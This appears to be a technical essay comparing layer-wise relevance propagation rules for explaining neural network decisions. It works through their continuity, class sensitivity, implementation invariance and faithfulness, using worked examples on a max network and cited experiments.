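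The ratio becomes very large near z = 0 for functions that are not zero there. Softplus with s = 1 outputs 0.698 at z = 0.01, so the ratio is about 70, although the slope is 0.50. Ancona and his co-authors found that the rule failed on networks with softplus or sigmoid neurons, where it concentrated the scores on a few features. A softplus copy of the network smooths gradient × input but can therefore make LRP-0 fail.

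### Biases and the stabilizer

LRP-0 still matches gradient × input when a neuron has a bias, as long as the bias receives its share of the relevance. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 3, 2 and −3 and its bias is 1. Its output is 3, and with a relevance of 3, LRP-0 assigns 3, 2 and −3 to the inputs and 1 to the bias. The input scores match gradient × input, but they sum to 2 instead of 3.

Some software leaves the bias out of the divisor to conserve relevance over the inputs. The inputs then receive 4.5, 3 and −4.5, which sum to the full output of 3. This can go badly wrong when the contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution is −4.9, the contributions sum to only 0.1 while the output is 1.1, so the rule multiplies every contribution by 11 and gives 33, 22 and −53.9. If it is −5.1, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0.9, so the factor is −9 and the inputs with positive contributions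 get negative scores.

LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the size of the divisor. For a neuron that is on, the rule becomes

R(j←k) = (aj·wjk / (zk + ε))·Rk

The proof by Ancona and his co-authors assumes that ε is negligible. A larger ε changes the explanation more than you would expect from a term usually described as a numerical safeguard. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε in effect replaces the slope of 1 with z/(z + ε), which rises gradually from 0 as the neuron switches on. LRP-ε is therefore continuous in a bias-free network. On the max network with ε = 0.1, the continuity ratio near (1, 1) approaches 13.5 instead of growing without limit.

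This continuity means that relevance is no longer conserved. With ε = 0.1, the scores at (2, 1) are 1.79 and 0.03, which sum to 1.82, and their distance from gradient × input is 0.24. Deep networks lose more relevance. If every weighted sum were 1, each layer would pass on 91% of the relevance it receives, and 22% would remain after 16 layers.

The right ε also depends on the size of the activations. Near (10, 10), the jump in gradient × input is ten times as large as near (1, 1), but LRP-ε still spreads it over a strip of about the same width, so the ratio rises to 141. An ε that smooths one layer may therefore have little effect on the next if the activations there are larger.

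### The beta hidden in LRP-0

Rewriting the shares of LRP-0 shows why it counts as an alpha-beta rule with a different alpha and beta for each neuron. An exciting input with contribution u receives

u/(P − N)·R = [P/(P − N)]·(u/P)·R

and an inhibiting input with a contribution of size v receives

−v/(P − N)·R = −[N/(P − N)]·(v/N)·R

The first bracket is alpha, and the second is beta:

β = N/(P − N)

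Beta grows without limit as the neuron approaches its threshold, while the relevance R = c·(P − N) shrinks to zero (c is the change in f per unit of the neuron's output). Their product, c·N, doesn't shrink, which causes the jump.

In a bias-free ReLU network, the scores jump because they do not shrink to zero before a neuron switches off. They stay bounded even when the divisors are small, because the relevance is equally small and the two cancel.

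A fixed beta makes a neuron's scores fade to zero as its output does, but they agree with gradient × input only where N/(P − N) happens to equal that beta. Here P is the sum of the positive contributions and N is the size of the negative ones. At (2, 1), the neuron max(0, x1 − x2) has P = 2 and N = 1, so its beta under LRP-0 is 1. LRP-α2β1 uses the same value and gives the same scores, (2, −1). Where x1 is larger than x2, each LRP-α2β1 score differs from gradient × input by |x1 − 2·x2|, so the two match only where x1 is twice x2. Each LRP-α1β0 score differs by x2, so that rule matches only where the inhibition is zero.

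Neurons in wide layers are usually far from such a match. Suppose each neuron has 512 inputs whose contributions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, roughly as in an untrained network. P and N are then both large and nearly equal, and the median beta of active neurons is about 13. A fixed beta of 0 or 1 changes almost every neuron in such a layer.

### LRP-γ

A less drastic option is to enlarge the positive contributions slightly before dividing. Montavon, Binder and colleagues cover this rule, LRP-γ, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), an overview of the method. It multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. An exciting input then receives

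(1 + γ)·u / ((1 + γ)·P − N)·R

and an inhibiting input receives

−v / ((1 + γ)·P − N)·R

This is again an alpha-beta rule, with

β = N / ((1 + γ)·P − N)

Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0. As γ grows, beta approaches 0 and the rule approaches LRP-α1β0. For values in between, beta is smaller than 1/γ in any active neuron without a positive bias. Such a neuron is active only if N is smaller than P, so the divisor is larger than (1 + γ)·N − N = γ·N.

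For a neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −3 and a relevance of 2, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 assigns the inputs 2.31, 1.54 and −1.85, not far from the 3, 2 and −3 that LRP-0 assigns. If the third contribution changes to −4.9 and the relevance falls to 0.1, LRP-γ assigns 0.28, 0.19 and −0.36, while LRP-0 assigns 3, 2 and −4.9.

LRP-γ is continuous for any γ above zero, under the same assumptions as LRP-α1β0, because at a neuron's threshold the relevance is zero while the divisor, γ·P, is positive. It also avoids the jump that occurs in LRP-α2β1 when inhibition vanishes, because its beta goes to zero together with N.

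The assumptions matter more here than for LRP-α1β0. With γ = 0.25, P = 4 and N = 5, the divisor is exactly zero. A hidden ReLU neuron with these values can be active only if it has a positive bias. But the last neuron of a classifier can easily have a raw class score of −1 with these values, and the rule would then divide −1 by zero. As with LRP-α1β0, the remedies are to apply an extra max(0, ·) to the output and to give positive biases a share of the relevance.

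### The exchange on the max network

For x1 > x2, the output neuron has only exciting inputs, and so does max(0, x1 + x2). Only max(0, x1 − x2) depends on γ. Adding up the shares gives

R2(x) = 0.5·γ·x1·x2 / ((1 + γ)·x1 − x2)

R1(x) = x1 − R2(x)

Gradient × input gives (x1, 0), so the distance between the two explanations is 2·R2. At (2, 1) this is 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

Continuity is worst at the diagonal. For the points (1 + gap, 1) and (1, 1 + gap), the ratio in Montavon and colleagues' measure tends to

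√2·(1 + 1/γ)

as the gap closes. No other pair of points has a larger ratio, because the slopes of R1 and R2 are steepest at the diagonal. The figures below come from these formulas, not from a published experiment:

| γ | Upper limit of β | Scores at (2, 1) | Distance from gradient × input at (2, 1) | Ratio for (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | none | (2, 0) | 0 | 143 | infinite |
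| 0.25 | 4 | (1.83, 0.17) | 0.33 | 6.80 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 2.80 | 2.83 |
| infinite (LRP-α1β0) | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The first step away from LRP-0 improves continuity the most relative to the distance it adds. Raising γ from 0 to 0.25 reduces the ratio from infinity to 7.07 and increases the distance from LRP-0 by 0.33. Raising γ from 1 to infinity adds another 0.33 but only halves the ratio.

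The disagreement with gradient × input is much larger close to the diagonal. At (1.01, 1), the distance from gradient × input is 0.96 for γ = 0.25 and 1 for LRP-α1β0. No continuous explanation can avoid this disagreement, because the gradient × input scores approach (1, 0) from one side of (1, 1) and (0, 1) from the other, a total difference of 2. A continuous explanation has a single value at (1, 1), so it must be at least 1 away from one of these limits. γ controls how quickly the disagreement fades as the input moves away from the diagonal.

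The difference between LRP-γ and gradient × input fades slowly. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 has a ratio of 8.7 near (1, 1), close to that of LRP-γ with γ = 0.25, and is practically identical to gradient × input at (2, 1). Judged only on continuity and agreement with the gradient, SmoothGrad makes the better trade here. But LRP-γ has the same ratio at every scale, while SmoothGrad's ratio rises to about 80 near (10, 10). LRP-γ also needs only one backward pass.

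### Capping beta

Binder, Weber and colleagues describe another compromise in the supplement to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). The alpha-beta rule passes on negative and positive relevance in the ratio β/(1 + β). They set this equal to N/P, the neuron's ratio of inhibition to excitation, and solve for β. The solution, N/(P − N), is the β of LRP-0. They then cap β at 3.

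The printed solution has a sign error that turns N/(P − N) into N/(P + N). For a bias-free neuron that is on, N/(P + N) is always below 0.5, so the cap would never apply. The starting equation and the cap both make sense only with N/(P − N).

On this reading, the rule is identical to LRP-0 when N is at most three-quarters of P. Closer to the threshold, it becomes an alpha-beta rule with α = 4 and β = 3. β changes continuously between the two cases and goes to zero as N does, so the explanation is continuous under the usual assumptions about biases and output.

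On the max network, the capped rule gives exactly (x1, 0) wherever x2 is at most 0.75·x1. Between there and the diagonal, it gives

R(x) = (2.5·x1 − 2·x2, 2·x2 − 1.5·x1)

The capped rule's largest ratio is √2·(1 + 3) = 5.66. LRP-γ has the same largest ratio when γ is 1/3, since both rules then limit beta to 3. But at (2, 1), the capped rule matches gradient × input exactly, while LRP-γ differs from it by 0.4. LRP-γ lowers beta in every neuron that has some inhibition, including those far from their threshold, where beta did not need lowering.

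The capped rule is as good as possible on this function. Gradient × input gives (4, 0) at (4, 3) and (0, 4) at (3, 4). These scores differ by 8 in total and the points are √2 apart, which gives a ratio of 5.66. Any explanation that agreed with gradient × input at two mirrored points closer to the diagonal, such as (4, 3.1) and (3.1, 4), would have a larger ratio.

I don't expect such a clean result in a large network. In the random layer with 512 inputs, N exceeds three-quarters of P in about 99% of active neurons, so the cap would apply to nearly all of them and the rule would be close to a fixed beta of 3. Training may change these proportions. Binder, Weber and their co-authors used the rule in faithfulness tests but did not measure its continuity.

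### Removing the division

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame small divisors for the poor heatmaps of LRP-0. Their formula for LRP-0 leaves the bias out of the divisor, and in that version scores really can explode. Their own rule, R-LRP, doesn't divide by the weighted sum at all. In a fully connected layer, the part that goes from neuron k to input j is

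R(j←k) = aj·wjk·Rk / M

where M is the number of inputs of neuron k. It has no parameter to tune.

LRP-0 scores a feature by summing, over all active paths from the feature to the output, the feature's value times the weights along the path. R-LRP omits the division that cancels the activations in LRP-0, so it also multiplies each path by the activations of the neurons on it. As a neuron approaches its threshold, its activation goes to zero, and so does the contribution of every path through it. R-LRP's scores are therefore continuous in a network of fully connected ReLU layers, but not in one with max-pooling, because R-LRP passes the relevance of each pool only to the largest value.

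On the max network, R-LRP gives x1 and x2 the scores x1²·f/6 and x2²·f/6. At (2, 1) the scores are 1.33 and 0.33, which sum to 1.67 instead of the output of 2. Doubling both inputs doubles the output but multiplies the scores by eight. Nyiri and Gibaru say their rule satisfies conservation up to a factor. This is a weak claim because the factor changes with the input, so any scores with a nonzero sum would satisfy it.

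When rescaled to sum to the output, R-LRP's scores at (2, 1) are 1.6 and 0.4. Their distance from gradient × input is 0.8, and the largest ratio for any pair of points is about 1.8. R-LRP falls between LRP-γ with γ = 1 and LRP-α1β0 on both measures.

In residual networks, the two branches of a block can have relevance of very different sizes, which produced visible artifacts in the heatmaps. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore divide each branch's scores by their sum, which can be small when positive and negative scores cancel. They evaluated the rule by blackening all but the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the classifier's accuracy. This doesn't test how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

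### Tests with perturbed inputs

The calculations on the max network predict that LRP-α1β0 is the most stable rule and LRP-0 the least. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, ran experiments that could have tested this on trained networks. They computed explanations with LRP-ε (ε = 0.1), LRP-γ (γ = 0.1) and LRP-α1β0 before and after an attack on the input. They used 500 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

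Some attacks were designed to change the predicted class, and others to change the explanation directly. The class attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.2. Carbone and her co-authors then took the 20% of pixels with the largest absolute scores in each of the two heatmaps and recorded what share appeared in both.

They mainly studied the network rather than the rule. They compared ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To explain a Bayesian network, they drew up to 100 sets of weights and averaged the heatmaps computed from each. This resembles SmoothGrad, with noise in the weights instead of the input. With 100 samples, a jump in one heatmap moves the average by only a hundredth of that jump.

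The averaged heatmaps were more stable under all three rules, though the gain on CIFAR-10 was modest. In one example with LRP-ε, the overlap was 0.46 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for a Bayesian one, even though the attack changed neither network's predicted class. In ordinary networks, heatmaps were fragile even for images whose class probabilities barely moved, so unstable predictions can't fully explain the fragility.

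The experiments don't show which rule is the most stable. The plots show how much each rule gained from the Bayesian network, so a rule that was already stable could look worse than one that started out unstable. The text doesn't rank the rules either.

The perturbations are also large for a test of continuity. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.2 moves the image by a distance of 5.6, compared with the radius of 0.1 that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched. All three rules multiply by the pixel value, so if black pixels have the value 0, they get a score of 0 until the attack brightens them. Some of the lost overlap may come from this multiplication, which no choice of γ can change.

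A more direct comparison is possible with the measurements in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. Besides the alpha-beta rules, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan tested LRP-γ with γ = 100 and γ = 1,000, and their third network was a Swin transformer, an image classifier that uses attention. The following table shows the median distance between two averages of 50 noisy copies each, as a multiple of the distance for LRP-α1β0. I calculated these multiples from their published ratios:

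| Network | LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | LRP-γ, γ = 100 | LRP-α2β1 | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 1.07 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1,461 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 338 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 14 | 22 | 7.3 | 11,557 |

The last column mostly reflects the larger scale of the gradient × input scores. The LRP columns are easier to compare because their maps all start from a relevance of 1. On the two convolutional networks, the LRP results follow the predicted order. They are almost the same for γ = 1,000 as for LRP-α1β0, and they get worse as γ falls.

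Still, γ = 100 should have been closer to the limit. In a ReLU network without positive biases, it keeps beta below 0.01, which makes the rule nearly identical to LRP-α1β0. The gap also widens with more copies, from 1.06 with 25 copies to 1.8 with 100 on ResNet-50, although the error of both averages should shrink at the same rate. A likely reason is that a few copies bring some divisor close to zero and produce enormous scores, and a larger sample is more likely to include such a copy.

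### Choosing γ in transformers

On the Swin transformer, LRP-γ was less stable than LRP-α2β1 even with γ = 1,000. Transformers don't satisfy the conditions that keep beta below 1/γ. Many of their layers have no ReLU, so a neuron can pass on a negative value, and its inhibition N can be many times its excitation P. If N is close to (1 + γ)·P, the divisor is close to zero no matter how large γ is.

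*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* gives a condition for choosing γ. For every neuron with some excitation, γ must be greater than 1 and large enough that the inhibition N is less than √γ times the excitation P. With γ = 100, inhibition must be less than 10 times excitation, and with γ = 1,000, less than about 32 times. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan did not check whether their networks met the condition, and the results for the Swin transformer suggest that many of its neurons did not.

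When the condition holds, the range of the scores has a provable limit, which is about 191,000 for 16 layers and γ = 100. In a ReLU network without positive biases, the ceiling on beta gives a much tighter limit. Each layer can multiply the total absolute score by at most 1 + 2/γ, so 16 layers with γ = 100 can multiply it by at most 1.02¹⁶, or about 1.37. With γ = 0.25, the same formula gives 9¹⁶, about 2 quadrillion, so it offers no useful guarantee for small γ in a deep network.

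Researchers have set γ by hand to very different values. Carbone and her co-authors chose 0.1, Nyiri and Gibaru used 0.25 as a common setting for convolutional networks, and the Swin experiment used 100 and 1,000. Such rules are usually used in transformers because the gradient is of poor quality. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to attention layers, describes gradient × input as efficient but noisy and low in faithfulness.

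The same γ can also give two different rules in a transformer. In a tutorial from TU Berlin, LRP-γ enlarges every positive weight, while the version in the Swin experiment enlarges every positive contribution. The two are identical when no input is negative, as after a ReLU. But if an input of −1 has a weight of 2, its contribution is −2. With γ = 1, the first version doubles this to −4, while the second leaves it at −2. The first version therefore strengthens some of the negative contributions that γ is supposed to limit.

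## What continuity costs: class sensitivity, invariance and faithfulness

If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" should differ from the heatmap for "dog". In deep networks, LRP-α1β0 produces nearly the same heatmap for both. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explain what causes this second drawback of the rule.

### How the class gets lost

Under LRP-α1β0, each neuron divides its relevance into shares that are zero or positive and add up to 1. The shares for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and multiplying the relevance at the output by each layer's matrix in turn gives the heatmap.

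Suppose every layer has two neurons, left and right. Each passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left, and another starts with all of it on the right:

| Layers passed | Share on the left, first class | Share on the left, second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
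| 10 | 0.50005 | 0.49995 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to 40% of its previous size, so after ten layers the two explanations are practically identical.

Sixt and his co-authors prove a general version, in which a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix if the matrices themselves approach a limit where no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The heatmap therefore has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its overall strength and sign can vary.

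The condition about right angles matters for convolutional networks. Two columns are at right angles when the corresponding neurons send relevance to entirely different neurons below. Neurons in a convolutional layer only receive input from a small patch of the image, so relevance from distant patches mixes slowly, whereas in a fully connected layer it mixes at once. A real network also has a limited number of layers, so the theorem describes a tendency whose strength has to be measured in experiments.

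The mixing that removes class information from the heatmap also makes it more stable. If a small change in the input moved all the relevance at the top of the two-neuron network from left to right, the share on the left five layers down would change by only 0.01. Some of the stability of LRP-α1β0 in deep networks may therefore come from its weak dependence on the upper layers, which determine the class.

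### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and his co-authors tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs with two trained networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared the heatmap for the correct class with that for a random class, using structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for LRP-α1β0 and the other class-insensitive methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one VGG-16 example, they rescaled the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to values between 0 and 1 and reported an L1 difference of 0.000371.

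In another test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down. This destroys the classifier, so its explanations should change. The LRP-α1β0 heatmaps stayed similar even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

The third test measured the loss of information directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Using five random vectors per photograph gave 1,000 paths. All the modified backpropagation methods reached at least 0.99, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which explains how the output differs from the output for a reference input. On a small six-layer network, the median for LRP-α1β0 was above 0.999999.

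In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine similarity separately at each location. A value near 1 therefore shows that the pattern within a location no longer depends on the upper layers, but the balance between locations could still depend on them. Comparing heatmaps for different classes doesn't have this limitation, so it is the stronger evidence.

Negative relevance can prevent the collapse. Suppose each neuron in the two-neuron network receives excitation from the neuron directly below it and inhibition from the other. LRP-α2β1 then passes on shares of 2 and −1, and the difference between the classes triples at each layer instead of shrinking. Any other difference also triples, including one caused by a tiny change in the input.

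Real layers have many inputs, and a moderate amount of negative relevance did not prevent the collapse. LRP-α2β1 still converged on both networks, and even LRP-α5β4 converged considerably on ResNet-50, though less strongly on VGG-16. Sufficiently large values of α and β avoid the collapse but make the heatmaps rather noisy. DeepLIFT avoids it because positive and negative relevance influence each other as they propagate back through the layers. When Sixt and his co-authors removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

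They suggest that few people noticed the problem because most photographs in the standard collections show a single object, so a heatmap that highlights it looks right for any class. They also accept that the loss may be harmless in some uses, such as predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local features are enough for the prediction and the scans contain no conflicting evidence.

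### Different rules in different layers

One response is to avoid LRP-α1β0 in the layers where it does the most damage. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes a composite that had become common practice. It uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. At the input it often uses a flat rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs.

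On a photograph of a cat and a dog, applying LRP-α1β0 to every layer of VGG-16 produced nearly the same heatmap for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog". Applying LRP-0 to every layer produced much noisier heatmaps that separated the two animals hardly any better. The composite highlighted different regions for the two classes.

To put numbers on such impressions, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside a box drawn around the object:

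μ = positive relevance inside the box / positive relevance in the whole image

This test assumes that the networks rely on the object. The researchers checked this by covering either the object or everything else with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more. They then applied the test to 50,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs with CaffeNet. They conclude that the composite improves both object localization and class separation.

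The PASCAL VOC results are better evidence about class sensitivity than the ImageNet results. Most ImageNet photographs have one labelled object, so a heatmap that ignores the class can still get a high μ. PASCAL VOC photographs can contain several classes, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed μ separately for each. If a cat and a dog occupy separate boxes, one heatmap can't put most of its relevance in both.

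*When Explanations Lie* also tests the composite. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the composite heatmaps, but mainly in how strongly each region of the image stood out. The details within each region stayed the same because the alpha-beta rule still controls everything below the fully connected layers. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent the collapse. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few layers are enough to mix the whole image.

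The composite also loses some continuity. If the fully connected layers use LRP-0, the relevance that reaches the convolutional layers is gradient × input for the fully connected part of the network, so it jumps whenever a hidden neuron in that part switches on or off. LRP-α1β0 then spreads these jumps over the image without removing them. Using LRP-ε instead of LRP-0 softens the jumps but loses some relevance. With either rule, the convolutional neurons, which are far more numerous, cause no such jumps.

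Contrastive LRP, another attempted remedy, subtracts the heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. The result depends on the class, but Sixt and his co-authors point out that the underlying collapse remains. When two heatmaps differ by less than a thousandth, their difference also consists largely of the small errors in either one.

### How much a randomization test can show

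Binder, Weber and their co-authors criticized the randomization test in 2023. The test randomizes the top layers first, so the activations in the lower layers don't change. A neuron with a very large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the layer above, whatever the new weights are. For example, if two neurons have activations of 100 and 1 and both get random weights from the same normal distribution, the first makes the larger contribution 99.4% of the time. An accurate explanation of the randomized network would still favour the first neuron, so it should partly resemble the old explanation.

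They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps do well on the test because any two noisy maps differ. Ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change would therefore reward noise, the opposite mistake from rewarding a constant explanation for its continuity.

This criticism weakens the test with random weights but not most of the case against LRP-α1β0, because the comparison between classes and the measurements with random relevance both used the trained network. Some similarity between two classes' heatmaps is legitimate, since the classes share all the activations below the output. But a similarity very close to 1 for a cat and a randomly chosen class is hard to justify that way, given that other methods got 0.4 to 0.8 on the same photographs.

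### One function, several networks

The gradient depends only on the function that a network computes. LRP also depends on the neurons that compute it, so it can violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with the same function get the same explanations. The function max(x1, x2) shows how badly. For inputs that are zero or positive, a smaller network than the one used so far computes it too:

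f(x) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2)

At (2, 1), both terms equal 1, so each gets half of the output of 2. The first term passes its relevance to x2, and the second passes its relevance to x1, the only input that increases it. LRP-α1β0 therefore gives the scores (1, 1), whereas it gave (1.5, 0.5) for the original network with three hidden neurons.

Both explanations are continuous. In the smaller network, the scores are (x1 − x2, x2) where x1 is larger and (0, x2) where x2 is larger, and the two formulas agree where x1 = x2. The continuity measure is √5 (about 2.2) for this network and √2 for the original. Both sets of scores also sum to the output, so neither property helps to choose between them.

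The smaller network's explanation is also asymmetric, although the function is symmetric in x1 and x2. At (2, 1), the larger variable, x1, gets half of the output, but at (1, 2), the larger variable, x2, gets all of it.

The mismatch can get much worse. Take the mirrored network, x1 + max(0, x2 − x1), and add two hidden neurons that both output x2. Give one of them a weight of 98 and the other a weight of −98, so that they cancel exactly. At (2, 1), the output neuron now has an excitation of 2 + 98 = 100, and 98% of the relevance goes to x2:

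| Network for max(x1, x2) | LRP-α1β0 at (2, 1) | Gradient × input at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with three hidden neurons | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
| x2 + max(0, x1 − x2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| x1 + max(0, x2 − x1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| x1 + max(0, x2 − x1) + 98·x2 − 98·x2 | (0.04, 1.96) | (2, 0) |

All four networks meet the conditions of the continuity proof. Someone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on x1 could publish the last one, and no test of its outputs would expose the change. (Gradient × input is invariant only away from the diagonal. At (1, 1), common software gives (0.5, 0.5) for the original network and (0, 1) for the second.)

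LRP-γ reduces the disagreement because it stays closer to the gradient. With γ = 0.25, the relevances at (2, 1) are (1.83, 0.17) for the original network and (1.67, 0.33) for the second. The total difference is 0.33, compared with 1 for LRP-α1β0.

Such differences are arguably acceptable, because LRP describes how a particular network computes its output, and these networks compute it differently. An engineer looking for redundant neurons might want an explanation that reveals them. But the arrangement of the hidden neurons depends largely on chance during training, and a patient or loan applicant is affected only by the function the network computes.

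Software can remove some of the differences in advance through canonization, which rewrites a network in a simpler form that computes the same function. For example, it can merge each batch normalization layer with the convolution before it. Canonization can't handle every case, because there is no obvious standard form for two quite different networks that compute the same function.

Transformers add further ways to rearrange a computation without changing the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, whose multiplication rule splits relevance equally between two factors. For example, the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, then x3 gets half of the relevance and x1 and x2 share the rest, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the scores are (12, 6, 6).

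They confirmed this on two small attention networks for handwritten digits, which had the same weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 1. These networks left out the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. The two multiplications can't be reordered with a softmax between them, so the experiment doesn't carry over directly to standard transformers.

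A continuous explanation doesn't have to depend on the implementation. The Shapley value, which SHAP approximates, is one example. To compute it, one switches features on one at a time, starting from zero, and averages what a feature adds over all possible orders. For max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 1.5. Similarly, x2 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5. LRP-α1β0 gives the same scores on the original network.

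Shapley values sum to f(x) if f is zero when all features are zero. They are the same for every network that computes f, and each score's Lipschitz constant is at most twice that of f, since the score is an average of differences between two values of f. But computing them exactly for d features requires evaluating 2^d combinations, about 10²³⁶ for the pixels of an MNIST digit. Random sampling makes SHAP practical but brings back the instability described earlier.

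### Removing the important pixels

Researchers can check an explanation's class sensitivity and invariance without testing whether its scores are accurate. Faithfulness tests address accuracy. The best known is pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring features first and records the network's output after each removal. Its result is the area under the curve of these outputs. A small area means that the output fell quickly, so the highest-scoring features did matter. The researchers who moved the handwritten "2" across the image ran this test on the same network in 2017, blackening a patch of 4 × 4 pixels at each step. The output fell faster with the LRP-α1β0 heatmap than with gradient × input or sensitivity analysis. This was an illustration on one network, and they warned that the result depends on how features are removed. A digit with black squares cut out may no longer resemble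 anything the network was trained on.

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores. At (2, 1) on the max network, gradient × input and LRP-α1β0 both rank x1 first. Removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and then removing x2 lowers it to 0, so the two methods get identical results. This kind of test can't detect that LRP-α1β0 assigns a quarter of the output to x2.

The similar test in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* covered both β and γ, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. The curves got worse when γ was too low, as they did when β was too high. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan show heatmaps of a tricycle for the Swin transformer, where γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1,000 is suitable.

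A high β and a low γ allow large positive and negative scores, and in ReLU networks they also give the worst continuity. In these tests, then, continuity and faithfulness improved together, while agreement with the gradient got worse. A plausible reason is that blackening part of a photograph is a large change that takes the input across many borders between linear regions. The gradient at the original image contains little information about how the network behaves in those other regions.

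The curves compare suitable settings with extreme ones, so they show which directions of change are harmful but not which setting is best. They also don't rule out a trade-off for other methods, such as the one Kiourti and her co-authors suspected after testing SmoothGrad.

### Faithfulness to small changes

Under another definition of faithfulness, the gradient is always faithful. For classifiers that have a gradient everywhere, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, call an attribution locally qualitatively faithful if the signs of its scores predict the effect of small changes. If a feature has a positive score, raising the feature's value slightly must raise the output, and lowering it slightly must lower the output. A negative score requires the reverse.

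They prove that any such attribution has to agree in sign with the gradient, meaning that a feature's score and its derivative can't have opposite signs. This is because if every small increase in a feature raises the output and every small decrease lowers it, the ratio of the output's change to the feature's change is always positive, so its limit, the derivative, is at least zero. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative scores.

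This restricts only the signs and always allows a score of zero, so an explanation that scores every feature zero passes. A stricter version requires that a zero score mean no effect, but for some functions no explanation can meet it. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a detector for unusual values, whose output rises as x moves away from 0 in either direction. At x = 0 the feature has an effect, but neither a positive nor a negative score describes it.

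To restrict the sizes of the scores as well, they define quantitative faithfulness. The scores s must predict the output after any small change h of the input:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h1·s1 + h2·s2 + … + e(h)

Here e(h) is an error that shrinks faster than h. This condition defines the gradient, so no other attribution satisfies it.

The result is a weaker objection to LRP than it seems. It relies on the gradient, which measures sensitivity, so it excludes every method that divides up the output, including gradient × input. For example, at (2, 1) on the max network, gradient × input gives x1 a score of 2, but the output rises by only 1 per unit of x1.

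The weaker requirement about signs does conflict with continuity. At (2, 1), LRP-α1β0 gives x2 a positive score, although a small change in x2 has no effect on the output. For max(x1, x2), no adjustment of the rule can avoid this if the scores must also be continuous and sum to the output. The smaller input must get a score of zero, so by continuity both scores must be zero wherever x1 = x2, but at (1, 1) they have to sum to 1.

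Any two of the three properties are possible. Leave-one-out, which scores a feature by how much the output falls when one removes that feature alone, keeps the correct signs and continuity but gives up the sum:

| Explanation of max(x1, x2) | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Sums to the output | Continuous | Correct signs off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (2, 0) | (1.01, 0) | yes | no | yes |
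| LRP-α1β0, original network | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.51, 0.5) | yes | yes | no |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) | no | yes | yes |

Potyka and colleagues dispute the common complaint that gradients are too unstable to be useful. They attribute the instability to discrete data, such as words or whole-number pixel values, where even the nearest neighbour of an input is a large step away. They also argue that scores should be robust only where the model itself is. The second point is reasonable, but discrete data doesn't explain every jump, because gradient × input also jumps for max(x1, x2), whose variables are continuous.

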